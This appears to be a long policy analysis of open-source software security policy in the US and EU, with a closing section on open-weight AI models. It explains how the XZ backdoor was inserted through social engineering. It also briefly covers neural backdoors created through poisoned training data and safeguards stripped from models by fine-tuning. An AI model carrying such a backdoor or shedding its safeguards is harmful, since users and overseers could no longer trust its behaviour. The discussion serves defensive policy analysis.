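CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by nearly $500 million. Æva Black, who had led CISA's open-source work, also left. The White House's papers on the interagency working group are now in the Biden administration's archive, and it is unclear whether the group still meets.

The systemic risk office would have had a harder job after the Office of Management and Budget withdrew Biden-era software security requirements and left agencies to choose their own approach. Each agency may now ask vendors for its own version of a software bill of materials, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). To pool those lists, the office would have had to persuade agencies to collect them and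 then reconcile the formats.

Biden ordered CISA and other agencies to write guidance on open source, and Trump amended the order but kept that requirement. CISA published its guide for federal agencies on 30 July 2026, and Black welcomed it. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, the guide advises agencies to check that a project is trustworthy before approving a component, keep a record of the components they use, and plan for flaws that have no fix yet. It also explains how agencies can contribute to projects.

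The guide covers much of what the initiative wanted from NIST, but it is for federal agencies, whereas the NIST framework was also meant for companies.

### The seven proposals in late 2026

In this table "none known" leaves open the possibility that an agency has done something without much publicity.

| Proposal | Nearest official step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal open source program offices | First office, at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, by August 2024 | Begun in at least one agency; no government-wide office known |
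| NIST framework for responsible use | White House summary of the idea, 2024; CISA guide, 2026 | Partly covered for federal agencies; no NIST framework known |
| Industry standard for contributing | Advice to federal agencies in the CISA guide | No industry-wide standard known |
| Office of Digital Systemic Risk Management | Homeland Security project to measure component use | Some mapping begun; no office known |
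| Target-of-opportunity fund at CISA | None known | No fund known |
| OSS Trust | National Science Foundation plan for security grants, 2024 | No trust known |
| Adopt-a-package | None known | Private schemes only |

The government has made the most progress on the proposals that cost the least. Existing budgets can cover a guide or a small office, but Congress would have to find hundreds of millions of dollars for the OSS Trust. The National Science Foundation planned to add a strand to a programme, launched in 2022, that helps open-source projects build organisations around themselves. The programme does not offer the steady pay for maintenance that the Trust was meant to provide.

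Only the NIST framework has a government document that credits the Atlantic Council. The office at the Medicare agency resembles the Council's first proposal, but companies had run such offices for years and the World Health Organization had opened one in 2022. CISA's mapping more likely came from the need to find Log4j, a problem every agency had faced, than from the Council's work.

### Europe

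The initiative's role is clearer in a German paper than in any American policy. Herpig's *Fostering Open Source Software Security* (May 2023) sets out a plan for a government open source office devoted to cybersecurity. He thanks the initiative and its Open Source Policy Network, "without which this project would not have come to life", and lists four people from the Atlantic Council among his contributors.

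The office Herpig proposes would do more than the one in the 2023 report. It would manage the government's own use of open source, and would also bring money and expertise to outside projects and help shape regulation. He admits there is no empirical data on whether such an office would work. Because his paper is a think tank's proposal, the initiative's part in it is evidence of influence on other researchers, but not yet on a government.

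The European Union has gone further than Washington in putting legal duties on vendors. Herpig notes that its first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act drew criticism in 2022 because it seemed to overburden maintainers. Under the final law, manufacturers must check the open-source components they build into products and tell the maintainers about flaws they find. The law does not cover people who publish code non-commercially. Foundations and other organisations that support projects meant for commercial use count as "stewards", which have lighter duties and do not face fines. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, according to JD Supra's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns*.

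The law puts responsibility where Scott and colleagues wanted it, but it compels action, whereas they mostly relied on encouragement. There is no evidence that they influenced it.

### XZ and the malicious maintainer

Unlike the Log4j flaw, the XZ backdoor of 2024 was put there on purpose. XZ Utils is a data compression tool that many versions of Linux include. Its one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, was struggling to keep up. Bansal and Scott (2024), in *The 5×5—The XZ backdoor*, describe how an account called JiaT75 began contributing useful work while other accounts pressed Collin to accept help. After Collin made JiaT75 a maintainer, JiaT75 replaced Collin's contact details with their own on a service that scans open-source projects for flaws, then published two versions of XZ with a hidden way in. The Intercept (2024) reported that the attacker had hidden code in test files.

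Anyone with the right private key could have run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed something odd and found the backdoor before it spread widely. During the response, CISA shared information through a channel it had set up with open-source organisations. It later released an exercise that projects could use to practise responding to a similar attack.

Bansal and Scott put five questions about the XZ Utils backdoor to a panel that included Black, then at CISA, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, and Scott himself. Tobie Langel of the OpenJS Foundation called the backdoor the first deliberate and nearly successful attempt to put malicious code into a widely used open-source library. Scott thought it was more sophisticated than earlier cases but not fundamentally new. Scott's view is the stronger one, because a similar attack had happened in 2018. The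 overworked maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, handed it to a stranger who had offered to help, and code for stealing Bitcoin then sat in the package unnoticed for months.

Scott argued that more support would have made Collin less dependent on a volunteer he did not know. This seems right, though incomplete, and it is a good reason to pay maintainers before they are desperate. But the attacker, JiaT75, offered the help an overstretched project needs and had a long record of real contributions, so a fund looking for someone to pay to work on XZ might well have chosen the attacker.

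The usual signs of a healthy project could also have been misleading. Under the 2023 Senate bill, CISA would have considered the number and activity of a project's maintainers when judging its risk. XZ would have looked healthier on that measure once JiaT75 joined. Scorecard rewards code review, but review protects a project only if the reviewer is honest, and XZ had hardly anyone besides JiaT75 to do it.

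The panel suggested some safeguards that did not depend on trusting the newcomer. Robinson described experiments with tools to detect tampering between a project's source code and its published version, roughly where the XZ attacker hid the backdoor. Black advised maintainers of widely used system components to be wary of strangers who seem too eager for access. Companies can run background checks on their staff, but Robinson said that open-source developers would neither accept them nor be able to afford them. A public fund would probably need to know whom it was paying, so it would have to find an identity check that maintainers would accept.

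## Does the argument carry over to open AI models?

Scott and colleagues wrote about software in their 2023 report, and companies have since released many open-weight AI models. Anyone can download these models' weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model produces from a given input. People often call such models open source. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as also requiring the developer to publish the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

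The Cyber Statecraft Initiative does not seem to have applied its infrastructure argument to open-weight models. Its AI programme covers cyberattacks, cyberdefence and the security workforce, according to DFRLab's *Examining the Future of AI*. *Hacking with AI*, a February 2024 Atlantic Council report by Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott, examines whether generative AI can help hackers, looking separately at the phases of an attack and the kinds of attacker.

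Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), published by the initiative, comes a little closer to addressing open models. He counts weights as one of seven data components of AI, and criticizes Washington for fixating on the quantity of training data and then on weights. Much of his advice is to use existing protections such as encryption and access controls. These help prevent theft, which hardly matters for weights that a company gives away.

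In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on open weights. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) answered that open weights have some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. No reply from the initiative is known.

Trey Herr and Stewart Scott have also worked with the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University. Choudhury (2024), in *Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI)*, named Herr as its policy lead. In May 2025 the forum sent a letter urging the White House to invest in open-source AI. The letter is poor evidence of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative's views, because Choudhury signed it for the forum and someone from the Open Source Initiative led the forum's policy group by then.

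The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) came from a separate commission, whose members included people from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and NVIDIA. Sara Ann Brackett, an associate director at the initiative who also worked on the 2023 report, wrote its chapter on supply chains. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) sets out the commission's call for more American open models but does not settle whether such models carry distinct risks and need different treatment from closed ones. Neither the initiative nor the commission has extended the 2023 argument to AI models, so applying it to them is an inference.

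### The software underneath

The argument applies unchanged to the open-source software that AI developers use. Brackett points out that nearly every AI system, including the leading commercial models, depends on open-source packages that somebody else wrote.

One of these packages is Ray, a framework for running large AI and data-processing jobs. In March 2024, a campaign called ShadowRay left thousands of companies that used Ray open to attack, according to the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*. A flaw in Ray, CVE-2023-48022, let attackers steal credentials, control servers remotely and corrupt AI models. The flaw was in ordinary software, and the companies exposed included OpenAI, whose best-known models are closed. R Street, a free-market think tank, nevertheless presents this as a danger of open-source AI.

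The commission wants the government to pay for independent security audits of critical packages and to encourage developers of AI infrastructure to move to memory-safe languages. Scott and colleagues wanted the OSS Trust to fund similar work. The commission's recommendation on open-source packages relies on federal money and incentives, and does not require AI companies to support the packages they use. By the initiative's reasoning, the largest AI developers should be among the first to pay. Several of them had people on the commission, though there is no evidence that they pressed to avoid such a requirement.

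### Too many bug reports

Open-source packages also need more attention than they did in 2023, because AI has made it easy to search them for flaws. At the start of 2026 many of the resulting reports were worthless. In January Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, after the share of valid reports fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, curl had received 20 reports in 21 days and none described a real vulnerability. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that an AI agent called OpenClaw let almost anyone search projects for bugs and submit reports automatically. Many senders could not answer maintainers' questions about their reports.

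The reports then got better, but the amount of work did not fall. Stenberg had already said in February that AI could find flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By April he expected to announce at least six new vulnerabilities with the next version of curl. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he writes that people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git and Python, told him they saw the same trend, though he calls this an unscientific poll.

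Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week in 2024 to five to ten a day by March 2026, a more than tenfold increase. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools.

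Each report can take hours or days to evaluate, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects. Even at two hours each, the kernel's reports would take 10 to 20 hours of work a day, though duplicates are presumably quicker to dismiss.

AI companies have offered some help. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says this scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. Such help is most useful to projects that lack the means to find flaws, but by 2026 many projects were short of people to check and repair them.

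The commission's audit plan has the same weakness. In 2023, maintainers could learn from a security review about flaws they would probably not have heard of otherwise. Now a review may only add to a long queue of unfixed flaws, unless the grant also pays somebody to fix what the auditors find.

The industry standard for contributing that Scott and colleagues proposed could help as well. Under that standard, anyone who reports a bug found with AI might be expected to confirm that it is real, check for duplicates and supply a fix. But their principle that the biggest users owe the most does not quite cover people who send these reports, who can create work for a project without using its code.

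### Models as components

Companies build open-weight models into their products, much as they do software packages. Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have used Chinese ones, according to Brackett. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that about 80 percent of the start-ups it sees using open-source AI rely on Chinese models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* names DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as the dominant families worldwide. A fault in a popular model could therefore reach many products at once, the systemic risk that worried Scott and colleagues.

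The Cyber Statecraft Initiative's proposed map of dependencies would be useful for open AI models because one company can adapt a model and pass it on to another, which adapts it again. The Atlantic Council's commission notes that US agencies have no common standard for recording where a model came from or what others have changed.

Such a map would not show what is inside a model. Programmers can often work out what source code does by reading it, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. Some attacks are fairly conventional. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes supposedly safe models from 2023 and early 2024 that contained code for stealing data or taking over the user's machine. A neural backdoor is harder to find. An attacker creates one by tampering with the training data or the model's design so that the model misbehaves when the attacker chooses. Sherman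 concludes that ordinary data security does not deal with this. Publishing the training data would at least let outsiders look for the cause, so the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition has some practical value.

Users can adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. The NTIA pointed out that this typically takes much less expertise and computing power than training a model from scratch. But correcting a fault at its source may require retraining, which few outsiders can afford. The commission cites a Stanford report which found that academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands.

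Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users did this by accident and standard tests missed it. Even when the developer releases a corrected model, a company that fine-tuned the old one may have to repeat the fine-tuning.

Open models also differ from open-source software in who maintains them. Companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so a change in business strategy is a bigger risk to users than a volunteer burning out. For example, the Centre for Future Generations thinks Meta releases some of its models to undercut closed competitors. China's government also appears to be considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to the R Street Institute. Users could keep the versions they had already downloaded but might get no more updates.

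The OSS Trust's grants for maintainers would do little about this, because universities and non-profits would need a lot of computing power to take over. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme that provides computing to researchers, gets about $30 million a year. A task force set up by Congress had recommended $2.6 billion over six years.

### Whether to release the weights

The R Street Institute sees open-weight models as a continuation of the open-source tradition that produced Linux. It accepts that they carry risks, such as tampering, and wants investment in testing and voluntary federal guidelines. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that also likens open models to open-source software, though Microsoft sells the cloud computing that customers use to run such models. A coalition of 76 companies has urged the US government to preserve access to open weights, according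 to the Royal Australian Air Force.

R Street's best evidence is that, within weeks of Anthropic restricting Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models together. R Street concludes that restricting a model makes an ability less convenient to use but does not contain it. This is only partly convincing, since the firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching code that may have none. If open models can do this work, attackers can download and use them too.

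The Centre for Future Generations warns against simply applying open-source policy to advanced models. Users can easily remove a model's safeguards, and thousands of versions without them are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. There is also no agreed test for what is safe to release. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for extra safety testing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable ones without presenting equivalent evaluations.

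The centre does not oppose open models, and wants European governments to buy from European companies that make them. It would require stronger evidence of safety as models become more capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system.

The US government declined to restrict open weights in 2024. According to Public Knowledge, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. That decision came almost two years before Mythos, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

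Scott and colleagues' principle works well for a company that builds a product on an open model. The company knows what the product is for and can pay to test it, and a regulator can find the company if it fails to do so. Nobody can recall every copy of an open model or of Log4j, but the company has a reason to replace a faulty model, just as a bank that found the flawed version of Log4j on its servers had a reason to remove it.

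Somebody who uses a model to write malware is also a user, and is clearly responsible for the harm, but assigning responsibility to them doesn't protect anyone. They want the version without safeguards and will ignore any update, and their victims may never have used the model. No one after the developer is likely to follow a rule, and the developer can do so only before releasing the weights. A policy against misuse therefore has to put duties upstream, where Scott and colleagues wanted no new ones. Their main reason was that maintainers are short of time and money, which hardly applies to Meta or Alibaba.

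Another option is to regulate the sites that host models. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the Commerce Department could require them to document each model's origins and scan for signs of poisoning. Herr's abandoned 2020 proposal similarly put pressure on code repositories. Scanning might catch a sabotaged model, but it would not stop people from misusing one that worked as its developer intended.

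Holding back a model may only delay its misuse. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. In that time, maintainers could fix many of the flaws that a new model finds, if there were enough maintainers and somebody paid them. Funding maintenance would make any delay more useful, though it cannot settle whether a company should release its weights.
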